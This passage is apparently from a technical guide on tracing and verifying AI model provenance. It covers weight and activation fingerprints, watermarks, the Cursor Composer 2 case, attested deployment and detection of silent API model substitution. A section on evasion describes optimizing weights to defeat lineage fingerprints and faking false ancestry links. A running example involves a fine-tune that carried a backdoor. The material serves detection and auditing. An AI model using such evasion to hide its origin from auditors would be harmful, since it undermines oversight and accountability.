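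The laboratory can start with checks that take little computation. If the company retrained only part of the model, the remaining tensors may be exact copies, so the laboratory can hash each tensor separately and look for matching digests. Two large trained tensors from separate training runs would practically never match by accident. A shared tokenizer or layer count is much weaker evidence of a common origin, because developers reuse both. According to Cisco, StableLM and Pythia have the same tokenizer but no weights in common.

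### Comparing weights directly

The simplest fingerprint is the cosine similarity of the weights. If a and b list the corresponding weights of two models, then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The result is 1 if the two lists are identical. It is usually close to 0 for models from separate training runs. A fine-tuned model and its base normally score close to 1, since their weights differ only slightly.

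Reordering the hidden units makes this measure unreliable. The small network whose two units were swapped and rescaled earlier started with the weights (1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 1). After the swap they are (3, −1, 1, 2, 1, 2), and their cosine with the original weights is 6/20, or 0.30. After the rescaling it is 0.19, even though the network still computes the same function.

An investigator can try to undo the reordering by matching each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. A method called Re-Basin does this, but it has to solve a large matching problem for every layer. It is often easier to compute a quantity that reordering and rescaling don't affect. In the small network, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives

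2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −1) = (5, 3).

The swapped and rescaled version gives 0.5 × (6, −2) + 2 × (1, 2), which is also (5, 3).

The same holds for a layer of any width. Let the matrix W_in hold the incoming weights and W_out the outgoing ones. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P and rescaling them with a diagonal matrix D changes W_in to DPW_in and W_out to W_outPᵀD⁻¹. When these are multiplied, D⁻¹ cancels D and Pᵀ cancels P, so the product is still W_outW_in.

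### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a fingerprint from this product. It applies to residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Most current language models are of this type. A block's input and output have the same number of entries, d, so the product is a square matrix. The method has six steps:

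1. For each block, compute M = W_outW_in.
2. Subtract the average of M's diagonal entries from each of them. In symbols, R = M − (tr(M)/d)I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix.
3. Write the entries of R as one long list and scale it to length 1. This list is the block's signature.
4. Calculate the cosine between every block of one model and every block of the other, and find the one-to-one pairing of blocks with the highest total.
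5. Average the cosines of the paired blocks. The result is the lineage score.
6. Compute the same score between the reference model and several independently trained models of the same architecture. The suspect counts as related if it scores higher than all of them.

Step 2 corrects for the pronounced diagonal that training generally gives residual networks, whether or not they are related. For example, two unrelated blocks with the products [[−3, 1], [0, −1]] and [[−2, 0], [1, −2]] have a cosine of 0.80, which wrongly suggests that they are related. Both diagonals average −2. Subtracting that average from the diagonal entries leaves [[−1, 1], [0, 1]] and [[0, 0], [1, 0]], whose cosine is 0. The effect was much smaller on real models. Among independently trained language models, the step lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015, and the method separated related from unrelated pairs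 perfectly even without it.

For their main language-model test, Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2-style models, with about 30 million parameters each, and derived fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions from them. (Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero.) They held back three families for the final test, which had 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. All the related pairs scored at least 0.855, and the unrelated ones scored at most 0.004. Some of the unrelated models were distilled from the reference models but trained from fresh weights.

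Plain cosine similarity also separated these pairs perfectly, so the new method has little advantage on undisguised models. To test it on disguised ones, Thakur and Khoury took published derivatives of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and shuffled the hidden units in each. The cosine with the base model lost more than 93% of its signal in every case, while the lineage score changed by less than one ten-millionth. The shuffled LLaMA-2 derivative had a lower cosine than OpenLLaMA, an independently trained model with the same architecture, so relying on cosine would have meant picking the wrong model as the relative.

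Re-Basin also handled shuffling, but it took 388 milliseconds per pair of small language models, while the lineage score took 5. The difference matters mainly when comparing thousands of models.

In another test, Thakur and Khoury compared LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models. Its official chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version from another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The seven independently trained models all scored close to zero. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven were below 0.00005, but their table lists OpenLLaMA at 0.0004, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the result.

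Seven comparison models are too few for a strong statistical claim, however. If a suspect outscores n independent models, the ranking alone shows only that an unrelated model would do so with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With seven models this bound is 12.5%, and lowering it to 1% would take 99. The bound also assumes that an unrelated suspect would be comparable to the independent models. The wide gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 suggests that the true rate of false matches is far below 12.5%, but the test can't show how far. For many architectures, nobody has trained even seven independent models.

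### Comparing activations

An investigator can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers each layer computes. This still requires the weights, but the models can have different sizes.

REEF, a method from 2025, feeds the same 200 prompts to both models. For each model, it calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, which gives a 200-by-200 table. It then compares the two tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 for a perfect match. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

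Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, retested REEF on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, which form seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones. Scores averaged 0.843 for the related pairs and 0.718 for the unrelated pairs, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5.

Part of the problem is statistical. With only 200 prompts and thousands of activations per prompt, the activations for any two prompts can look almost completely different. Each table then consists mostly of its diagonal, where every prompt matches itself, so any two tables look alike. Tang and colleagues got a score of 0.976 for unrelated random numbers, which a corrected formula lowered to 0.001.

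But even with the correction, REEF couldn't reliably separate the two groups. The averages fell to 0.801 and 0.646, and the groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b was more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b than to its own instruction-tuned version. This is probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights of the seven base models with random numbers, their average similarity dropped from 0.69 to 0.46.

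Tang and colleagues propose comparing how activations change from one layer to the next. They report that this distinguishes related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging or permutation. They have an interest in showing that REEF falls short, but anyone can check their criticism because the models are public. Their own method needs independent testing.

### Comparing outputs

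An investigator who can't get the weights has only the suspect model's outputs to work with. IPGuard, an older method for classifiers, uses inputs on which the reference model is nearly undecided between two answers. Separately trained models should disagree on many of these inputs, while a copy should mostly give the same answers as the reference model. Thakur and Khoury adapted IPGuard for their benchmarks and got weak results. A randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 91% of the time for the small language models, but only 70% of the time for a set of simpler networks.

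VAIL, a company that compares model behaviour, uses software that gives each model the same fixed text and reads the logits, the scores that the model assigns to all possible next tokens. The software uses the logits to build a linear approximation of the model and records the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues. This method can't be used on a service that returns only text, because it needs the logits.

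Chang and colleagues, of Cisco and VAIL, tried this on 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these started from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and the rest from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue. On average, they made up 28.1% of the matches for Nemotron models based on Qwen, 20.4% for those based on NVIDIA's own weights, and 3.9% for those based on Llama.

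The averages are in the right order, which would be very unlikely by chance. But individual models' shares ranged from 0 to 54% in the Qwen group and from 1 to 38% in the NVIDIA group, so an investigator who found a share of 25% for a single suspect model couldn't tell which group it belonged to.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco released a free program that combines several weight-based fingerprints. The Model Provenance Kit works in two stages. The first compares the models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If that doesn't settle the question, the second stage computes five signals from the weights:

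- how the vectors that represent tokens are arranged relative to one another;
- how the lengths of those vectors are distributed;
- the values in the normalization layers, which are small and change little during fine-tuning;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the cosine similarity of a sample of the weights.

The kit combines the signals it can compute into a score between 0 and 1. It also compares tokenizers, but this doesn't affect the score.

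The seven independent models in the LLaMA-2 test have the same layer count and dimensions as LLaMA-2, so a matching architecture doesn't prove that two models are related. Cisco says that the first stage can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. The kit presumably doesn't apply this rule literally and sends such pairs on to the second stage, since it correctly identified OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-2 as unrelated. A match from the first stage alone still needs to be confirmed by the weight comparison.

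Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70, and reports four errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) of 98.1%, and a recall (the share of related pairs the kit found) of 94.6%. These figures imply that the four errors were three missed relationships and one false match.

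Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers. Such changes explain why the kit would miss a relationship, but it is less clear why they would make two unrelated models match. One false match in 56 pairs is a rate of 1.8%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be well below 1% or nearly 10%.

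Chang and colleagues also applied the kit's weight signals to 37 Nemotron models, using the 15 nearest neighbours of each. Qwen's average share of these neighbours was 20.9% for the models based on Qwen, 11.9% for those based on NVIDIA's weights, and zero for those based on Llama. VAIL's fingerprints had put the three groups in the same order. Qwen made up 12.0% of this catalogue, so the models based on NVIDIA's weights were no closer to Qwen than average in their weights, though they were closer than average in their behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, but so could differences between the two catalogues.

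### Searching among many candidates

The kit can compare a suspect model with one named candidate or search a database of about 150 base models. A search is more likely to produce a false match because it makes many more comparisons. If 1% of unrelated models matched by accident, which is lower than the kit's measured rate, a search of 150 models would produce 1.5 false matches on average. At the same rate, a search of the more than two million models on Hugging Face would produce more than 20,000.

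If the true parent is in the database and the kit has a 95% chance of finding it, the search of 150 models gives an average of 0.95 correct matches and about 1.5 false ones, so only about 39% of the matches are correct. In a search of all two million models, if only one were related to the suspect, about one match in 21,000 would be correct. In practice, a popular base model has many descendants, which would also be correct matches. False matches would come in groups too, because a model that resembles the wrong base by accident will probably resemble that base's fine-tuned versions.

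The coastline laboratory is in a better position because it suspected marlin before running any test. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the match = odds before × (0.95 / 0.01),

so a match multiplies the odds by 95. If the laboratory thought that descent was as likely as not, the odds become 95 to 1, or about 99%. If it had no suspicion and coastline came up in a search of 150 models, the odds beforehand were only 1 to 149, and the same match raises the probability to 39%.

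A score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one that barely passes, and a second test can remove many of the false matches. If the second test also had a false-match rate of 1% and its errors were independent of the first's, the search of two million models would leave about 200 false matches, and the search of 150 would usually leave none. But two tests that both compare weights probably aren't independent. The investigator can also rule out candidates that appeared after the suspect did, without further testing.

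### Which changes the fingerprints survive

The table compares the two weight-based methods. On the small language models, the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

| Change | Lineage score (Thakur and Khoury) | Models tested for that score | Cisco's kit on its 111 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning | 0.980 | small language models | found all |
| Long further training | 0.336 | CodeLlama and LLaMA-2 7B | missed at least one model with a rebuilt vocabulary |
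| Pruning of up to 70% of the weights | at least 0.855 | small language models | not listed |
| Quantization to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | small language models | found all |
| Merging an adapter into its base model | at least 0.996 | small language models | tested, no separate figure |
| Averaging with an unrelated model | rises with the share inherited | 20 pairs of simple networks | not listed |
| Permutation of hidden units | practically unchanged | four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | not listed |
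| Fewer or narrower layers | no score possible | none | missed at least one distilled model |

Most of these figures come from tests that the methods' developers designed, on models far smaller than the ones people use. The results for permutation and lengthy further training are more informative because they involve real models.

The threshold also depends on the kind of network. In a larger test on simple networks, some unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.20, which would be a clear match among the small language models. A network that had lost 85% of its weights still scored 0.58. An investigator therefore needs independent models with the suspect model's architecture to set a threshold, and can't borrow one from another study.

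Permuting a model's hidden units should affect only part of Cisco's score. It would disrupt the direct comparison of weights, but three of the five signals depend on the token vectors or the normalization layers, which it doesn't change. This is a prediction, because Cisco's list of test cases doesn't include a permuted model.

### Conclusions that a match doesn't support

A match usually identifies a model's family rather than its version. LLaMA-2's chat version and Vicuna had almost the same score against their common base, although different groups made them for different purposes. Tidetalk 2.0 would likewise score high against coastline-7b and every other model lightly fine-tuned from coastline-7b. To check whether stormchat was a parent, an investigator could subtract coastline's weights from those of tidetalk and stormchat and compare the differences, since tidetalk contains 40% of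 the change that Ben's fine-tuning made. This would work only if nobody had permuted the units.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. The lineage score is the same in both directions, so the company could answer the coastline laboratory by claiming that coastline descends from marlin. Establishing the order would require release dates, signed records or entries in a transparency log. Thakur and Khoury mention a 2025 method, MoTHer, that recovers a family tree, but it needs a collection of related models and can't be applied to a single pair.

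A high score also doesn't show that the files are intact. Quantized models scored 0.999 even though practically all their weights had changed, so a small malicious edit would hardly affect the score. Users who want to check that they have the exact files that were released still need a digest.

A company may have legally derived its model from another. The licence may allow anyone to fine-tune and rename the original model, or the company may have a private agreement with the producer.

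People also disagree about what counts as descent. Cisco, in its Model Provenance Constitution, counts a distilled student as a descendant of its teacher. Thakur and Khoury count the same pair as unrelated unless the student inherited weights. An expert witness who reports that two models are "related" should say which definition they mean.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for descent: official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints themselves, or an authoritative outside analysis. If the evidence is unclear, it treats the models as independent. Cisco reasons that a false match can immediately lead to an accusation, while other checks will catch a missed relationship. This is sensible in a licensing dispute but less convincing when someone is looking for every model that might have inherited a backdoor, because there may be no other checks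 and investigating a few unaffected models takes little effort.

### Watermarks

A producer who expects copying can put a watermark in the model before release. One kind is in the weights. The producer chooses, say, 64 secret weighted sums of the model's weights and a secret string of 64 bits. An extra term in the training objective pushes each sum above zero if its bit is 1 and below zero if it is 0. To check a suspect model, the producer computes the same sums from its weights and compares their signs with the secret bits. Another kind is in the model's behaviour. The producer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and can then check a suspect model's answers without access to its weights.

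The advantage over a fingerprint is that the producer can calculate the rate of false matches, whereas a fingerprint's error rates have to come from experiments. If the secret sums are random, an unrelated model has one chance in 2^64, or about 18 quintillion, of showing all 64 bits.

But watermarks often don't last. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of image-classifier watermarks by Lukas and colleagues, which found no scheme that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent. A producer also can't add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded, so watermarking would not help the coastline laboratory now.

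Like a signature, a watermark doesn't prove who trained the model, because someone who copies the model could add their own watermark. To show which watermark came first, the producer would need an earlier copy of the model without the second one, preferably with a timestamp.

### Evasion and false matches

Someone who knows which fingerprint an investigator will use can alter a model to weaken that fingerprint. Thakur and Khoury tested this by optimizing the weights of small networks to lower the lineage score while keeping the outputs as close as possible to the original. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated network increased the error by only 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. They don't claim that these figures hold for large models or other attacks. If evasion increased a large language model's error as little, many people would accept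 the loss, so a low score doesn't prove that marlin is unrelated to the model it is suspected of being derived from.

People can also fake a link between two models instead of hiding one. A developer may want a mediocre model to pass for a descendant of a famous one, or an accuser may design a fingerprint to match a competitor's model. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false ownership claims.

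Some precautions make deception harder. The accuser should fix the method, the threshold and the reference checkpoint before examining the suspect model. Ideally, the accuser will also have published the checkpoint's digest in a transparency log before the suspect model came out. A neutral examiner can run the same test on other independent models to estimate its false-positive rate. Several unrelated kinds of evidence also help, since someone who disguises the weights may leave traces in the tokenizer, the configuration or the software around the model.

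### Composer 2 and its undeclared parent

A trace of this last kind exposed the best-known undeclared parent model of 2026. In March, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched Composer 2 without saying that it was based on somebody else's model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy server and found the model's identifier in plain text. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* gives it as `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" apparently stands for reinforcement learning.

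Accounts differ on who established the link. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says the link came out after Kimi employees investigated the model. AI Engineering's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* credits Fynn with finding the identifier and adds that Moonshot staff tested the tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. Moonshot's staff may have been following up on Fynn's discovery. A shared tokenizer alone would have been weak evidence, as StableLM and Pythia show.

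The identifier was better evidence, but it was still only a name Cursor's engineers had chosen and could have changed. Cursor settled the question by confirming that it had built the model on Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company extended Kimi K2.5, first by continued pretraining on mostly code and then by reinforcement learning. Fynn had described the model as essentially Kimi with extra reinforcement learning, which was right about the parent but left out the continued pretraining.

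The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base. Composer 2 is still a direct descendant under Cisco's definition because Cursor started from a trained Kimi checkpoint, regardless of how much training followed.

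Outsiders could use Composer 2 only through Cursor's service, so they had no weights to compare with Kimi's. Even with the weights, the result might have been unclear, given how far CodeLlama's score fell after long further training.

According to Financial Express, Moonshot later confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorized commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Fynn was right that Cursor had used Kimi, but the problem was a missing credit, not a stolen model. Composer 2.5, which Cursor launched in May, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint.

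## Verifying the version in use, on one's own machines and behind an API

Cursor's customers had no weights to compare with Kimi's. People who have checked a model's files can face a similar problem, because the model that answers a request may have been loaded from different files.

Suppose a harbour office downloads tidetalk 1.2, verifies Ana's signature and starts a service for boat owners. Even so, an engineer could point the service at the wrong folder, or the serving software could load an adapter or take its chat template from a startup option. The office could also be running two versions while it tries out a new one. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that traffic-splitting rules in serving systems such as KServe and Ray Serve can send users to another version without any change to a model file. The office therefore has to check the model where a program loads it and record what answered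 each request.

### From download to first answer

On its own machines, the office can put every copy of the service through the same five steps:

1. Fetch the model by commit or digest, not by name alone.
2. Verify the files against the signed manifest.
3. Check policy. The signer, model and version must be the expected ones, and somebody must have approved the adapter, template and serving software that go with them.
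4. Load the model from the location just verified, which nobody else should be able to write to.
5. Log the digests of everything the service loaded, and refer to that record in the log entry for each answer.

If any step fails, the service should not start. That includes failures of the check itself, such as a missing signature file.

Caleta, a small program that runs llama.cpp on a single computer, does much of this. According to *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), the program won't start if the model file is missing or has the wrong size or digest. It writes llama.cpp's startup command itself, clears inherited settings that could override it, and rejects options that would swap in another model. It can then save a record of the digests and settings, without any prompts or answers. The record is unsigned, so it is useful to the operator but weak evidence for anyone else. Caleta also doesn't stop anyone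 from replacing the file between the check and the load, so it still needs the protected storage in step 4.

### Model delivery in Kubernetes

Larger services often run on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines and starts them in small groups called pods. Before a pod starts, an admission controller can read its specification and refuse container images that lack a valid signature. But the model usually isn't part of the container image. A helper program downloads it after the controller has approved the pod, so the controller can check only the model's address. Somebody can change the file at that address before the download begins.

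In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compared three ways of delivering a model with KServe. The tests used one rented server and files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, each a tiny working model padded with random bytes. The times below are medians of five runs with the largest file, which is about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Delivery method | First start | Later start on the same machine | Can an admission controller tie the reference to the bytes? |
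|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes mounts the model as an image | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds | yes |
| A second container in the pod holds the model | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds | yes |
| A helper program downloads it from object storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes | no |

Image delivery is slower the first time because the machine writes the data to disk twice. It then keeps a copy, whereas the download method fetches all 140 GB again for every new pod. Kliukovkin wrote the code for the fastest method, so he has an interest in the result, but he published his data and scripts. The absolute times depend heavily on the server's fairly slow disk and exclude loading a real model onto a GPU.

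He also measured how much time checking a digest adds. Hashing the 140 GB during the download added less than 0.1%, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything back from disk. An operator who hashes during the download therefore has little reason to skip the check to save time.

Kliukovkin found that operators still have to set up signature enforcement for downloaded models themselves. He has proposed building the check into KServe's download program, which handles every byte of a downloaded model. The proposal was still under review when he wrote. Even with this check, if only the model server restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the download program again, so the server reloads the files without rechecking them.

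### The model-validation operator

Sigstore's model-validation operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, automates part of the verification. When someone creates a pod with the right label, the operator inserts a small container that verifies the model's OMS signature before the model server starts. Red Hat donated the operator and ships it with its own signing product.

Kliukovkin, whose own proposal competes with the operator, lists several limits. The operator checks files that are already on the pod's disk and has no information about how KServe fetched them. It can't require a particular digest, so an older model with a valid signature from the same producer could presumably pass. It also acts only on pods that carry the label, so a cluster needs another rule to refuse model servers without it. The operator does have an experimental mode that keeps rechecking the files while the service runs,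 which would narrow the gap after a restart.

### Tying a running service to a digest

All these checks produce records that the operator could falsify. An outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs remote attestation, in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a statement of what it runs.

To verify a model's version, the statement has to cover more than the serving program, since the same program can load any weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The TEE's measurement covers the serving program, the weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. The agency publishes the approved digests in a transparency log beforehand, and an auditor compares the measurement with them.

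The auditor also has to know that the measured machine produced a given answer. Otherwise, an operator could show a genuine statement from one machine when another produced the answer. In Bicakci's design, the TEE generates a new signing key when it starts, and the hardware's statement certifies that key. The TEE then signs each answer together with the digests of the input and the measurement. An auditor can check a disputed score months later without seeing the weights or the rubric.

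This is a proposed design that has not been tested. As Bicakci says, it would show that the declared model processed the application, but would not show that the score was fair. The measurement also has to include any adapter, or an operator could use one to change the model's behaviour after the check.

### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Attestation can also protect a model's owner. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for builders who let customers run confidential weights on the customers' own machines, where the builder otherwise has only a contract to rely on. The weights travel encrypted, and a service called a key broker decides who can decrypt them. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the process:

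1. The builder and the custodian, who runs the broker, sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software.
2. The customer's machine asks the broker for a random challenge that it can use only once.
3. The machine's hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of its software and a newly generated public key.
4. If the statement satisfies the manifest, the broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so that nobody who merely passes the statement along can read it.
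5. The machine has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key.

In Siddique's example, the broker releases the key to software with an approved measurement and withholds it after the measurement changes. But according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and runs entirely in one ordinary Python program. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPUs, so they show that the decision logic works, but not whether real hardware would keep the weights secret. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

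As with other uses of TEEs, extracting a signing key would defeat the scheme. Approved software can also leak the weights if it has a function for exporting them. Siddique therefore wants somebody to review the software before adding its measurement to the manifest.

The scheme only indirectly helps a customer find out which version is running. The manifest identifies the weights and the software allowed to run them, and can link to an OMS signature on the same weights.

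### Why API customers can't hash the model

A customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights, so they have nothing to hash. If the provider reports a digest, the customer can't tell whether it belongs to the model that answered. Open weights don't solve this, because the customer can hash the public copy but not the one on the provider's machines.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical answers, so comparing answers can't replace checking a digest. A dishonest provider can also interfere with the comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers who recognize benchmark questions and treat them differently, or who randomly mix answers from the right model and a substitute.

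### Version names and change notices

Many providers offer dated names, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, alongside general ones. By offering a dated name, the provider promises that the model will stay the same, so customers should use one where it exists and record it. They should also follow the provider's change notices, because requests for even a specific name can be redirected to another model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. It announced the change in its public changelog, but a program that still used the old name would have kept receiving answers, now from the new model.

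The best-known example of a changed model is a 2023 test by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The versions tested were explicitly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), so the test is poor evidence that providers change models secretly. Cesarano and Monperrus nevertheless cite it as a silent update with no way to select the earlier version. The test shows that a newer version can be much worse at a particular task, which is a good reason to test before switching.

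### Watching for unannounced changes

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for silent changes themselves. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. Every hour for more than four months, their software sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) and requested one token. The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the software compared averages over 24 requests with those over the next 24 and reported only unusually large differences.

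It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the dated GPT-4o version above. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

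The changes remain "suspected" because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. New hardware or software could cause a jump without any change to the weights. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned when they were requested.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses only the model's text output. It searches for prompts for which the model assigns almost identical probabilities to two possible first tokens. When the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero, most prompts always give the same first token, but these can give either of the two tokens across repeated requests. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

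Each check sends five such prompts three times each, for 15 requests in all. An initial 50 requests per prompt establish the normal pattern. One prompt wouldn't be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

In tests on nine open models, a randomly chosen changed model looked more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers also followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The changelog confirmed at least one of these, Together AI's replacement of Mistral-7B.

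Both methods detect only changes made after monitoring begins, so they would treat a wrong model as normal if the provider was already serving it. They also could not monitor about a fifth of the endpoints tested, because searches found no suitable prompts for them, even with extra reasoning tokens.

### Detecting partial substitution

A provider could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Answers can get worse by accident too. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

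Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to detect this from 200 ordinary requests. The auditor needs a copy of the weights that the provider claims to serve. For each answer, the auditor's software calculates how surprising the text would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

Here s_t is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. An answer from the claimed model should have a z near 0, and a z above 3 is suspicious.

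Honest providers complicate the test because they use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. These differences tend to shift the z values of all the answers together, so the software first picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero, then counts the answers whose z values are still above 3. For longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it raised an alarm if more than 5 in 200 exceeded 3. If a provider substitutes 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the wrong model.

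The table shows how often the test detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
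| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. An auditor who tested the endpoint with the highest rate every month would get a false alarm about once every 14 months. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that false-alarm rate to 0.5% per pair of tests, but it would also cut a detection rate of 69% to 48%.

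These results come from a company preprint that simulated substitutions by mixing answers from different models, so the researchers did not catch a provider actually substituting a model. An alarm also doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Endpoints using four-bit weights passed with short answers, so a customer who paid for full precision might not notice the substitution.

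*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compares an API with an authentic local copy of the model. It reports better detection than earlier methods for full substitution, quantization and harmful fine-tuning. But when Mei and colleagues adapted that test to allow for the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions in their main comparison. Neither test works on closed models such as Claude, because an outside auditor can't run the claimed model. Customers of those models have to rely on monitoring for changes and on what the provider tells them.

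### Signed statements from the provider

A provider could sign a statement with each answer, giving the model version, the digest of its weights, the time, and the digests of the request and answer. Without a TEE, the customer would still have to take the provider's word for it. But a customer who later found evidence that the provider had substituted another model would have a signed false statement about a particular answer, which is more useful in a dispute than a general promise on a website.

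With a TEE and a design like Bicakci's, the hardware would also support the statement. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are too slow for ordinary use. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) cite a system that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Rolling back tidetalk 2.0

The harbour office answers 20,000 questions a day. On 3 March it starts sending 10% of them to tidetalk 2.0, and on 10 March it starts sending all of them. Early on 20 March, Ben announces that his sailing-forum data contained a backdoor, and Ana withdraws tidetalk 2.0. The office now has to find the answers that version gave and restore what it ran before.

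Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every response with the identifiers of the checkpoint, prompt template, search index, filter settings and decoding settings behind it. The office needs a few more, because its two assemblies differ in several ways:

| Component | Old assembly | New assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | tidetalk 1.2, root digest 8d35… | tidetalk 2.0, root digest e17d… |
| Adapter | none | none |
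| Tokenizer and chat template | c19a… and 72f4… | 0ab6… and 93de… |
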